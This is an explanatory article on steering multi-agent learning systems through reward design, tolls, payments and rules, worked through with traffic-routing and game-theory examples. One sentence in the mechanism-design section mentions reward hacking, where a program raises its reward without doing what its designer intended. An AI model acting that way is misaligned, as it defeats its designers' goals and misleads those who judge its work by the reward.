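# Steering Groups of Learning Agents with Rewards and Rules, and Who Gets to Set Them

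## How rewards and rules shape agents that learn

A learning agent is a person or program that changes its behaviour in response to rewards. Its reward is a number that it tends, by training or inclination, to increase, such as points in a game, money in an account or minutes saved on the way to work. When many agents learn at once, each is part of the environment in which the others learn, and the group can end up badly off even though every member has become good at its own task. Economists, game theorists and computer scientists study how to prevent this. In their accounts, a designer works out the rewards, payments or rules that should lead the group to a chosen result.

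Many programs of this kind learn by reinforcement. They act, receive positive or negative feedback, and shift towards the actions that brought more reward. *Training Artificial Intelligence to Compromise* (Conn, 2016) illustrates the work of the Harvard professor David Parkes with a self-driving car that is about to turn left across traffic. One part of the car steers, another controls the speed, others watch for obstacles, and each has its own goal. Parkes asks which rewards to give the parts so that the car as a whole behaves well. Drivers who share a road network pose the same problem, although they are people and not parts that someone built.

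### From the wanted outcome back to the rules

Game theory predicts where self-interested agents will end up by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), two agents who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gets an agent more whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both defect and get 1. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate.

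The problem is that each agent's reward leaves out how its choice affects the other agent. An agent that defects against a cooperator gains 2 and lowers the other's reward by 3; against a defector, it gains 1 and lowers the other's reward by 4. An externality is a harm or benefit that an agent's choice causes others but that its own reward leaves out.

Judging mutual cooperation to be better for the group also requires a welfare function, which is a formula that scores outcomes for the group as a whole. A common choice is to add up the rewards, which gives 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 for one-sided defection and 2 for mutual defection. Scoring each outcome by the reward of its worst-off member gives 3, 0 and 1, which reverses the order of the last two. Choosing a welfare function therefore involves a judgement about what the group should want.

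Mechanism design starts from the outcome a designer wants and works back to rules under which self-interested agents will produce it, whereas most of game theory takes the rules as given and works out the behaviour. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what agents do or report into outcomes and payments. For example, an auction's designer may want the item to go to the bidder who values it most, even though only the bidders know their own values. Under one well-known rule, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If a bidder values the item at 10 and her rival bids 7, she pays 7 with any winning bid, so she gains nothing by bidding above 10, and if she bids 5 she loses the item and misses a gain of 3. If she values the item at only 5 but bids 8 against the same rival, she wins and pays 7, which is 2 more than the item is worth to her. Honest bidding is best in every case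 because her bid determines whether she wins but not the price she pays.

Garrido-Merchán treats writing a reward for a single learning agent as the one-agent case of the same problem. The problem is harder with several agents because the best behaviour for each depends on what the others have learned. His comparison also explains reward hacking, in which a program raises its reward without doing what its designer wanted, much as a contractor might exploit a badly written contract.

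### Three levers

A designer who owns the agents can write their rewards directly, as a carmaker can for a car's steering and braking systems. One such reward, the difference reward, gives each agent the group's score minus the score the group would have had without that agent.

A designer cannot rewrite the aims of commuters or of programs that belong to another firm, but can add a toll, a subsidy or a fine. Each agent then responds to the sum of its own reward and the payment, so a payment too small to outweigh the agent's original preference does not change its behavior.

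The remaining way to steer agents is to change their environment, meaning the actions open to them and what follows from those actions. A road authority can close a street, limit the number of cars on it or widen it. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) considers making some roads slower on purpose so that drivers spread out better. In *Routing Games* (2007), Roughgarden proves that drivers who choose selfishly spend no more time in total than a perfect planner would need to route twice as many drivers through the same network. For one standard model of queueing, this means that doubling every road's capacity and letting drivers choose selfishly does at least as well as perfect routing on the original roads.

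These methods overlap (a high enough toll has the same effect as closing the road), but they require different kinds of power. Writing the agents' rewards requires owning the agents, adding payments requires money or the right to charge, and setting new rules requires control of the place where the agents act.

### Two roads and a toll

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Every morning a fixed number of drivers travel from a suburb to a station. Road A is long and wide and always takes 60 minutes. Road B is short and narrow, and takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers on it.

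If no one intervenes, everyone takes B, because it is never slower than A and is faster whenever anyone is on A. The trip then takes everyone 60 minutes, the same as if B did not exist.

Now let *x* be the share of drivers on B. The average travel time is

60(1 − *x*) + 60*x* · *x* = 60(1 − *x* + *x*²),

which is lowest at *x* = ½. Half the drivers then spend 60 minutes on A, half spend 30 on B, and the average is 45. This split does not last by itself, because anyone on A could switch and save nearly half an hour.

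The price of anarchy is a ratio that measures how much worse the equilibrium (the worst one, if there are several) is than the best possible outcome. Here it is the average travel time at equilibrium divided by the lowest possible average, which is 60/45, or 4/3. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) credits Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou with proposing the measure in 1999 and Papadimitriou with naming it in 2001. Roughgarden shows that the ratio can't exceed 4/3 in any network with a very large number of drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic, and delays that rise in a straight line with traffic. If delays can rise ever more steeply, the ratio has no upper limit. For example, if B takes 60 minutes times *x* raised to a high power, it stays fast until almost everyone is on it. Moving a few drivers to A would then make the trip much faster for everyone else, but no driver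 has a reason to switch.

These are worst cases. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an estimate of between 1.11 and 1.22 for Singapore, which can only overstate the true ratio. Garrido-Merchán uses a later theorem of Roughgarden's to extend the 4/3 limit to drivers who are still learning. The limit applies to the long-run average of no-regret learners, agents that over time do on average as well as the best single route they could have kept to.

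A toll closes the gap by charging each driver for the externality. A driver who joins B spends 60*x* minutes on it and also slows everyone already there. The total delay she adds for them is the traffic on the road multiplied by the rate at which delay grows with traffic, which is also 60*x*. At the best split this is 30 minutes, so the designer sets a toll on B that drivers regard as worth 30 minutes. Counting the toll as time, A takes 60 minutes and B takes 60*x* + 30, and the two are equal exactly when half the drivers are on each. Beckmann and colleagues proved in 1956 that tolls set this way produce the best traffic pattern on any such network, and *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) still uses the same formula.

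### Where the gain goes

The toll has cut the average journey from 60 minutes to 45, but no driver is better off. Drivers on A still spend 60 minutes, while those on B spend 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30. Since half the drivers pay it, the toll averages 15 minutes per driver, which is exactly the time saved, so the whole gain is collected as toll revenue.

If the authority returns the toll revenue in equal shares, every driver ends up at 45. The refund has to go to drivers on both roads, since refunding only B's users would cancel the toll and send everyone back to B. If the authority keeps the money, the drivers gain nothing from changing their habits. A cap on B would lead to the same traffic but another division of the gains, as the table shows.

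| Arrangement | Cost to a driver on A | Cost to a driver on B | Average travel time | Revenue kept, per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | (nobody there) | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Toll of 30, revenue kept | 60 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Toll of 30, equal refund | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Only half the drivers allowed on B, no toll | 60 | 30 | 45 | 0 |

*All figures in minutes, with money converted at the value drivers put on their time; costs are after any refund.*

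Under the cap, whoever gets a place on B gains, so the body that assigns the places decides who benefits, as does the body that holds the toll money.

This holds beyond the two-road example. In *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005) prove that when delays rise linearly with traffic, tolls of this type never reduce drivers' combined cost in time and tolls. In light traffic, the tolls can make drivers worse off. If only a quarter of the usual drivers travel, they all take B and spend 15 minutes there, which is already the best possible traffic pattern. The formula still charges each of them the equivalent of 15 minutes, doubling their combined cost without changing anyone's route.

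Other tolls can help drivers even without a refund. Cole and colleagues use a network that Dietrich Braess made famous in 1968. Drivers choose between two routes, each with a wide road that always takes 60 minutes and a narrow road that takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers on it. They split evenly, and each trip takes 90 minutes. If an instant link is added between the midpoints of the routes, everyone uses it to take both narrow roads, and each trip takes 120 minutes. A toll on the link equivalent to at least 30 minutes stops drivers from using it, so trips take 90 minutes again and nobody pays. The textbook tolls, which are on the narrow roads, also cut travel time to 90 minutes, but each driver pays the equivalent of 30 more, for a total of 120. The toll on the link works because it has the same effect as closing the link. Cole and colleagues show that when the delay on each road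 is a linear function of its traffic, no set of tolls without refunds can help drivers more than closing the right roads would.

If a private owner charges a toll of *t* minutes on road B, the share of drivers on B is 1 − *t*/60, so revenue averaged over all drivers is *t*(1 − *t*/60), which is highest at *t* = 30. An owner who cares only about profit would therefore set the same toll as a public-spirited planner, and an observer counting cars could not tell which of them had set it. The two tolls match in this example but need not in general. *Toll Caps in Privatized Road Networks* (2018) notes that tolls can serve profit instead of efficiency, and cites a study of competing road owners in which tolls are higher, and capacity lower, than would be best for society.

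### Three roles in setting a toll

The term "the designer" tends to merge three jobs that different people can hold: choosing the goal, computing the rules and enforcing them. An engineer who calculates that the toll on B should be 30 has not shown that average travel time is the right thing to minimise, or settled who should keep the money. Those are choices of goal, and they belong to the rule-setter, the person or body with the authority to choose the goal and put the rules into force. The rule-setter may or may not be the designer.

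No formula can settle the goal when the people affected disagree about it. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions, so somebody has to decide which condition to give up.

Computing the rules is also hard, because the designer may lack the necessary knowledge. The right toll depends on how many people drive, and *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) works through an example in which the designer guesses wrong. The designer expects only a quarter of the drivers and sets the toll on B at 15. If all of them turn up, three quarters take B and the average journey is 48.75 minutes, which is better than with no toll but worse than the 45 minutes that was possible. On large networks, even full knowledge may not be enough. Cole and colleagues show that, under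 a standard assumption of computer science, no fast method can guarantee tolls that bring drivers' combined cost of time and tolls below 4/3 of the lowest achievable.

Enforcement means collecting the toll and dealing with drivers who do not pay. Conn notes that mechanism design normally assumes a manager who oversees the whole system, whereas the parts of a self-driving car have to work without one making the final decisions. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) list which congestion price would be best for human welfare as an open question for AI research. They also warn that some capabilities that help agents cooperate are close to those needed to coerce or exclude others.

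### The main views

One camp holds that well-chosen rewards and payments can steer a group of learning agents, whether a single designer sets every reward or pays agents that belong to others. A second camp holds that rules and incentives always leave gaps, and that agents that care only about their own reward will find them, so agents must also give some weight to the welfare of others. A third camp holds that the people who live under the rules should choose them, however good the designer's calculations are. The camps disagree about how much a designer can know, whether learning agents settle into the behavior the incentives favor, and who may choose the welfare function and spend the revenue.

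## The case for steering: one designer writes every agent's reward

Steering is easiest to defend when a single designer owns every agent. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer made this case in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* in the late 1990s at NASA's Ames Research Center, with satellite constellations and communication networks in mind. Each part of such a system learns by reinforcement, with little or no central control. Wolpert and his colleagues compare the designer to a government that uses antitrust law to change how companies behave. The government has to add its incentives to aims the companies already have, but for a designer "the entire 'psychology' of the individual agents is at our disposal". Because the designer wrote the agents' aims, it doesn't need auctions or similar devices to get honest reports from them.

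They claim that the designer can give each agent a private reward such that the group's score rises as each agent learns to increase only its own reward. For this to work, the private rewards have to meet two requirements.

### Alignment and learnability

The first requirement is alignment. If one agent changes its action while the others keep theirs, its reward must rise exactly when the group's score rises. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, call a system with this property "factored". No agent in such a system can improve its own reward by acting alone at a Nash equilibrium, so none can raise the group's score alone either. The score may still be below its maximum, since raising it might require several agents to change at once.

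The second requirement is learnability, meaning that an agent's reward must depend mostly on its own action. If the reward changes mainly because of other agents' actions, the agent needs many trials to find out whether its own action helped.

A purely selfish reward, such as a vehicle's own travel time, is usually easy to learn from but leaves out the harm to others. Giving every agent the group's score is perfectly aligned, but the score depends on everyone. The difference reward is a compromise that keeps the alignment and removes much of the noise. If *G* is the group's score, agent *i* receives

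*Dᵢ* = *G*(everyone's actions) − *G*(everyone's actions except *i*'s).

The second term does not depend on what *i* does, so any change in *i*'s action changes *Dᵢ* and *G* by the same amount. Whatever the other agents contribute independently of *i* appears in both terms and cancels. Wolpert and Tumer named this the "wonderful life" utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him. Some noise generally remains, and according to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, a group cannot in general have rewards that are both aligned and perfectly learnable for all its agents.

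### Ten vehicles on two roads

Suppose the two roads from the previous section now carry ten vehicles. Road A still takes 60 minutes, and road B takes 6*n* minutes, where *n* is the number of vehicles on it. Selfish vehicles can all end up on B, for a combined travel time of 600 vehicle-minutes. The best split is five on each road, which takes 5 × 60 + 5 × 30 = 450 vehicle-minutes.

With *n* vehicles on B, the total is 60(10 − *n*) + 6*n*². Removing one vehicle from B leaves 60(10 − *n*) + 6(*n* − 1)², so under the difference reward a vehicle on B is charged

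6*n*² − 6(*n* − 1)² = 12*n* − 6.

That is its own travel time of 6*n* plus the 6(*n* − 1) minutes by which it delays the others. A vehicle on A delays nobody, so its charge is just its own travel time of 60 minutes.

| Vehicles on B | Travel time on B | Total for all ten | Charge for being on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 456 | 42 |
| 5 | 30 | 450 | 54 |
| 6 | 36 | 456 | 66 |
| 8 | 48 | 504 | 90 |
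| 10 | 60 | 600 | 114 |

*All figures in minutes.*

A fifth vehicle chooses B because 54 is less than 60, but a sixth stays on A because its charge on B would be 66. Five vehicles therefore settle on B, which is the optimum. The charge works like the earlier toll, except that it is only a number in each vehicle's program and nobody collects any money.

Giving every vehicle the group's total would favor the same split, but the vehicles would have trouble finding it in a larger system. Suppose a designer scores a thousand vehicles together, spread across a hundred towns that each have ten vehicles and their own pair of roads. While the vehicles are still choosing roads at random, the total has a day-to-day standard deviation of about 200 vehicle-minutes. A vehicle that wrongly joins B as the sixth adds only 6 vehicle-minutes, which is hard to detect among much larger changes unrelated to its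 choice. The difference reward cancels out the other ninety-nine towns, so the only remaining noise comes from the nine other vehicles in its town.

### The bar experiments

Wolpert and colleagues tested the three kinds of reward on a version of a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur. Every week, each of 168 simulated agents chooses one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with *x* visitors produces a total enjoyment of *x* · e^(−*x*/6), which is highest at six visitors and falls towards zero as the bar fills up. The agents used the same simple learning method throughout, and the experimenters averaged the results over 50 runs.

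Under the selfish reward, which gave each agent an equal share of its night's enjoyment, total enjoyment started low and got worse as the agents learned. With the group's score as everyone's reward, the agents reached the optimum, but they took 1,250 weeks when only one night counted and 6,500 when all seven counted equally. With the difference reward, they reached it more than 4 times faster in the first case and more than 30 times faster in the second. The difference reward also required less information, because each agent only had to know the attendance on its own night.

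The bar in this experiment has room for 42 happy visitors a week, but there are 168 agents. When all nights count equally, total enjoyment is highest with six visitors on each of six nights and the other 132 agents on the seventh. The total is then about 13.2, compared with 3.1 if the agents spread out evenly, but the 132 get almost nothing. The difference reward keeps them where they are, because any of them that moved to a quieter night would make it slightly less enjoyable for the others there. This inequality doesn't matter to a designer whose agents are pieces of software, but it would matter if the agents were people or worked for different people.

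A second experiment showed how the difference reward can fail. Wolpert and colleagues made some agents leaders and gave each leader two followers that copied its choice of night. The calculation removes a leader but leaves its followers' choices unchanged, although the followers would have gone wherever the leader went. With payoffs chosen to exploit this error, the group performed badly and got worse over time. Performance jumped to the optimum once the program detected which agents moved together and gave each trio a common reward. The difference reward is therefore reliable only if an agent's action has little effect on what the others do, or if the designer knows about that effect and accounts for it.

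Wolpert and Tumer later found that removing an agent is not always the best comparison. In runs with 60 agents, they also tried replacing the agent's action with an average one. This keeps the reward aligned because the subtracted term still does not depend on the agent's own choice. Using the average action did well in all six variants of the problem, while removing the agent did slightly worse when agents attended on more nights. Rewarding each agent with the group's score did poorly in every variant.

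### Larger groups

*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) confirmed that a shared score becomes noisier as the number of agents grows. In a simple congestion game where all agents receive the same score, the variance of each agent's learning signal rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, so agents in a large group have to average over far more trials to learn anything.

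One common response is to reward each agent for its own part of the work. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) reports that drones learn faster and perform better with individual rewards, and attributes this to the unclear signal a shared reward gives when there are many drones. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) splits the network's total cost so that each agent's reward reflects the costs at its own location. Agents rewarded this way may neglect each other, a problem Le and Ta (2026) call the "reward dilemma" in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*. When evaluating an agent's action, their method counts another agent's reward only from the moment the action could have affected it. In their analysis,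 the reduction in training data ranges from none, if every agent immediately affects every other, to a factor equal to the number of agents, if none affects any other.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) compares the three kinds of reward while keeping the learning algorithm fixed. Eight simulated agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a fire on a grid, and the score measures the amount of burning, so lower is better. Over eight training runs for each reward, the typical score was 26.6% with a shared reward, 24.7% with a local reward for treating cells at or next to the fire, and 20.9% with the difference reward. The difference reward did better than each of the others in all eight matched comparisons. It credits an agent only for burning that the agent prevented, while the local reward credits two agents for treating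 the same cell and credits work that saves nothing.

Moghaddasi's result depended on calculating each agent's contribution exactly. The simulator replayed each step without that contribution but with the same random events. In a test under an earlier set of rules, the variance of the measured contribution was 934 times larger when the two versions had different random events. Many systems cannot be replayed this way, so researchers often train a neural network to estimate each agent's contribution instead. In the wildfire test, that approach scored 27.0%, no better than the shared reward. Four of the networks predicted the team's results well, but their estimates of how much individual actions contributed were 9 to 42 times too large.

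The designer can compute difference rewards for the ten vehicles from just a count of the traffic on B, because the designer has a formula for the delay. Without a formula, the designer needs a simulator and an extra run for every agent. This supports the complaint in *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) that difference rewards "scale poorly and require privileged information".

Yang and Liu argue that the noise in difference rewards also grows with group size. How serious this is should depend on how the agents interact. In the thousand-vehicle example, the noise from other towns cancels completely, but if all thousand vehicles shared one road, everyone's choices would affect everyone's charge. Yang and Liu instead calculate an efficient state of the whole system in advance, such as a balanced load across servers, and tell each agent whether its action moved the system towards that state.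 In a task of assigning computing jobs to servers, this worked with up to 1,500 agents, a scale at which the standard shared-reward methods failed to converge. But the designer must already know roughly what a good outcome looks like.

Developers of language-model teams face the same difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that runs of Kimi's Agent Swarm reach 1,500 coordinated steps, and warns that one final reward spread over so many decisions gives a weak and noisy signal. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the old remedy, rewarding each model with the team's result minus the result when that model is removed. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) stresses that a model's contribution can depend on which other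 models are on the team. For instance, if two models can each solve a problem alone, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a difference reward of zero.

### When some of the vehicles belong to others

So far the designer has written every vehicle's reward. Now suppose five of the ten vehicles belong to other people and drive selfishly. All five take B. A designed vehicle that joined them would face a charge of 66, so the designed vehicles stay on A, and the total travel time is still 450 minutes. But the designed vehicles now spend 60 minutes on the road every day, while the selfish ones spend 30.

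With eight selfish vehicles, B takes 48 minutes and the total rises to 504 minutes. The designer can't lower it, because both of its vehicles are already on A.

Even so, 504 is better than 600. For simple parallel roads with linear delays, *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) proves that if a fraction *α* of the vehicles count their effect on others, the total is at most (4 − 2*α*)/(3 − *α*) times the optimum. This limit falls steadily from 4/3 when every vehicle is selfish to 1 when every vehicle counts its effect on others.

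On other networks, partial control can make traffic worse than no control. Suppose road A takes 50 minutes instead of 60, and five of the ten vehicles are selfish and hold permits for a third road, C, which always takes 31 minutes. The other five can use only A or B. If all ten drive selfishly, the five without permits take B for 30 minutes each, the permit holders take C, and the total is 305 minutes. Now suppose a designer gives the five without permits the difference reward. Each is penalized for the time it adds to the total, which is 54 minutes on B and 50 on A, so one moves to A. If nobody else reacted, the total would fall to 301. But B would now take a permit holder 30 minutes, one less than C, so one switches to B and the total rises to 324. This repeats until all five vehicles without permits are on A, all five permit holders are on B, and the total is 400. As with the leaders and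 followers, the reward is calculated as if the other agents' choices were fixed, when they aren't.

Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, worked out how bad this can get when some vehicles cannot use every route. On the class of networks he studied, with linear delays, mixing in vehicles that count their effect on others can raise total travel time to as much as 1.5 times its all-selfish level. The worst case occurs when half the vehicles are selfish. If the selfish share *s* is below one half, the worst case is 1 + *s* times the all-selfish level, so a designer who wants to guarantee that total travel time rises by at most 5% on every such network has to control at least 95% of the vehicles, or hardly any.

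The requirement is much weaker on favorable networks. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) proves that adding such vehicles never increases total travel time if the network consists of roads joined end to end or side by side and every vehicle can use every route through it. A controller can also do better by assigning routes directly and planning for how selfish drivers will respond. *Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents* (Sharon, Albert and colleagues, 2017) calculates what share of vehicles such a controller would need to reach the optimum on models of six real road networks. The share ranged from 13% in Sioux Falls to 53% in the Chicago region and tended to rise with network size. Reaching the optimum cut total travel time by a modest 1.75% to 5.1%.

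In all these cases, the burden falls on the vehicles that comply. When all ten vehicles were on B, every trip took 60 minutes. In the five-and-five case, the designed vehicles still take 60 minutes, so the selfish ones get the whole saving of 150 vehicle-minutes. An owner of all ten vehicles could accept this, because it benefits from the total saving and can rotate its vehicles between the roads. But a person who owns just one designed vehicle would do better to switch it back to selfish driving. It would become the sixth vehicle on B and take 36 minutes instead of 60, adding 6 minutes to each of the other five trips. Sharon and colleagues therefore imagine a voluntary scheme that pays drivers when they sign up.

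## The case for steering: paying agents that belong to others

Paying drivers to join a routing scheme, as Sharon and colleagues suggest, is an example of a designer adding payments to rewards it cannot change. With unlimited money the designer could buy any behaviour, so the question is how little money is enough. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, call this the steering problem. In their setting, a designer watches agents play the same game many times and tries to move them to a chosen equilibrium with payments and, in some cases, advice.

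### Paying for a stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, they get 4 each. A hunter who chooses hare always gets 3, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. A hunter who expects the other to choose stag with probability *p* earns 4*p* on average from stag, so stag is worth choosing only if *p* is above three quarters. Two learners who start by choosing at random will therefore drift towards hare and stay there. Zhang and colleagues plot a similar stag hunt in which learners from three of four starting points end up in the worse equilibrium.

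Now suppose a designer promises a stag hunter 3.1 if the other hunts hare, but only 0.1 if both hunt stag.

| Choice | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag, no payment | 4 | 0 |
| Stag, with payment | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

Stag is now the better choice whatever the other hunter does. Once both hunters have learned this, the designer never has to make the large payment. A flat subsidy of 3.1 for hunting stag would also work, but the designer would have to pay it to both hunters in every round.

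If the other player hunts hare, a payment of exactly 3 would make hunting stag and hunting hare equally good, so the extra 0.1 breaks the tie. The extra isn't needed in this game when both hunt stag, since 4 already beats 3, but in some equilibria a player would do equally well by switching, and a general scheme has to allow for that.

The idea of promising a large payment that never has to be made goes back to Monderer and Tennenholtz, who in 2004 called it *k*-implementation, where *k* is the amount the designer ends up paying. They observed that a designer can sustain an outcome without paying anything only if it is already an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an agent gets 3 when both cooperate and could get 5 by defecting, so a designer who can only hand out money must pay each agent at least 2 in every round to keep both cooperating.

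### Payments that shrink over time

Zhang and colleagues extend this to agents about which the designer knows very little, assuming only that the agents are no-regret learners. An agent's regret after *T* rounds is how much more it would have earned, including payments, had it played the best single strategy in every round. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than *T*, typically like √*T*, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

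The first case is a game in which everyone makes one choice at the same time, with rewards between 0 and 1. An agent that plays its part in the target equilibrium receives a small bonus *α*, plus 1 more if anyone else strays. If all the others comply, complying was already a best choice for the agent, and the bonus makes it better than straying by at least *α*. If somebody else strays, the agent gets at least 1 + *α* by complying and at most 1 by straying. So each round in which an agent strays adds at least *α* to its regret.

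After 10,000 rounds, an agent whose regret grows like √*T* has a total regret of about 100, or 0.01 per round. With a bonus of 0.1, it can stray in at most about a tenth of the rounds. The designer pays the bonus in most rounds and the larger sum in about a tenth of them, which adds roughly another 0.1 to the average payment. A bigger bonus would reduce straying but cost more. The best compromise is a bonus *α* of about the square root of the average regret. Both the average payment and the distance from the target then shrink in proportion to *T*^(−1/4), which is 0.1 at 10,000 rounds.

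The constants in the theorem matter in practice. For two agents whose regret is exactly √*T*, the bound is about 0.57 after 10,000 rounds and takes about 10 million rounds to fall to 0.1. Zhang and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise these constants.

The average payment per round shrinks toward zero, but the total keeps growing. If the average falls like *T*^(−1/4) over *T* rounds, the total grows like *T*^(3/4), to about 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and a million after 100 million. Zhang and colleagues prove that some growth is unavoidable, because any fixed total budget fails over a long enough horizon. In their proof, two agents do well by choosing the same action, either A or B, and the designer wants them to choose B. The agents play A whenever doing so is an equilibrium under the current payments. To move them off A, the designer has to promise enough that at least one agent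 would gain by switching to B, and the agents can then make choices that collect more than half a unit in payments. A designer with a budget of *M* can afford this at most 2*M* times, after which the agents play A forever. They build up only limited regret in the process, so they still count as no-regret learners.

This result concerns the agents that are hardest to steer among those the definition allows. A simpler learner that has settled on stag may well keep playing it after the payments stop.

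### When the designer sees only what happens

In a game with several moves, such as poker, a strategy is a complete plan, including what the agent would do in situations that never come up. A designer who sees the whole plan can still achieve the *T*^(−1/4) rate. But usually the designer sees only the moves the agents actually make. In that case, no fixed limit on the payment per round is high enough to steer the agents in every game.

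Zhang and colleagues show why with a stag hunt for *n* agents. In most rounds, one randomly picked agent chooses alone and gets ½ for hare or nothing for stag. With probability 1/(*n* + 1), the whole group hunts instead. The agents choose in turn, starting from a random member. If any agent chooses hare, the hunt ends and everyone gets nothing. If all choose stag, each gets 1. No agent can tell which kind of round it is in.

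Everyone hunting stag is the best equilibrium, but suppose everyone is hunting hare. The designer could pay an agent for choosing stag when it is alone, but would then have to keep paying after the whole group had switched to stag. The only other time the designer could pay it is in a group hunt when the agent goes first, chooses stag and sees the next agent choose hare. This happens 1/*n* as often as the agent gives up a hare worth ½, so the payment has to exceed *n*/2. With 100 agents, the payment must be more than 50 times the most any agent can earn from the game in one round.

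Steering becomes possible again if the designer may raise the largest payment in proportion to *T*^(1/8) as the number of rounds, *T*, increases. When all agents have kept to the target, each gets a small bonus. When any agent has deviated, each agent that kept to the target gets the large payment. The proof is harder than before because complying is no longer an agent's best choice regardless of what the others do, and an agent may have reason to comply only once most of the others do. Zhang and colleagues show how to set the two payments together so that the agents still reach the target, but the guarantee weakens to *T*^(−1/8), so halving the bound takes 256 times as many rounds instead of 16 times as many.

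They also consider a designer who has a welfare function but has to work out, while steering, which equilibrium is best.

| What the designer knows and sees | Bound shrinks like | At *T* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Target known; strategies seen, or a game with one simultaneous choice | *T*^(−1/4) | 0.10 |
| Target known; several moves, only play seen | *T*^(−1/8) | 0.32 |
| Target worked out on the way; strategies seen | *T*^(−1/6) | 0.22 |
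| Target worked out on the way; several moves, only play seen | open problem | – |

*Bounds on the average payment and the distance from the target, constants omitted.*

### Why some targets need advice

The targets so far have given each agent a definite action. In a mixed equilibrium, agents choose at random with particular probabilities, and payments alone may not be enough to steer them there. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each gain 1 if their choices match and lose 1 if they differ. In one equilibrium, each agent tosses a coin, and both get an average of 0. But agents might always play some equilibrium of the game with the current payments, and avoid randomising whenever they can. If these agents match, the designer has missed the target. If they settle on different choices, the designer must be paying each of them at least 2 to stay there. They toss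 coins only when the payments have ruled out every equilibrium without randomness, which again takes payments above 2 for combinations they will sometimes play.

The designer can avoid this problem by doing the randomising itself and privately recommending an action to each agent. Following the recommendation is then a single strategy, which the designer can reward as before. The designer can also coordinate the recommendations, much as a traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other. With advice, Zhang and colleagues can steer agents to any outcome in which no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation, at the same rates as in the table.

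### Designers that learn what to pay

These theorems assume that the designer knows the game. Other researchers train a program to find good payments by trial and error. This is difficult because a payment doesn't improve the group's score in the round when the designer makes it. It only affects how the agents learn, so the benefit comes later.

In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) deal with the delay by having a planning program look one learning step ahead. The program calculates how a change in its payments would alter each agent's next adjustment, and how that adjustment would alter the sum of the agents' own rewards. It then changes the payments in the direction that raises the sum most.

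They tested it on pairs of simple learning agents in three social dilemmas. In all three, each agent got 3 if both cooperated, and both began by cooperating a quarter of the time. The planner could add or take away up to 3 per agent per round. After 4,000 rounds, the experimenters switched the planner off and let the agents continue for another 4,000. The table gives the chance that both agents cooperated, averaged over ten runs.

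| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never any planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 rounds after switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Without the planner, cooperation survived in the stag hunt, where it is an equilibrium, and collapsed in the prisoner's dilemma, where it isn't. Results varied widely from run to run in chicken, a game in which defecting is the better choice only against a cooperator and the worst outcome is for both to defect.

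The planner's spending on the prisoner's dilemma nevertheless fell towards zero while the planner was running, because it could also impose fines. At first it rewarded cooperation. Once the agents mostly cooperated, it stopped paying rewards and instead punished defection, which was rarely necessary. A designer who could only hand out rewards would have to pay each agent at least 1 in every round of this game, because defecting against a cooperator brought 4 instead of 3. Fines remove the need for these permanent payments, but they require agents that cannot leave.

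In another version, Baumann and colleagues let the planner only move money between the agents. Cooperation hardly changed in chicken, but it fell to 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma and 69.2% in the stag hunt, with very uneven results between runs. If both agents hunt hare, moving money from one to the other cannot make hare less attractive to both. Cooperation dropped more, to 61.3% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52.2% in chicken, when the planner had to estimate the effects of its payments from samples of play. The payments were also 4 to 11 times as large across the three games.

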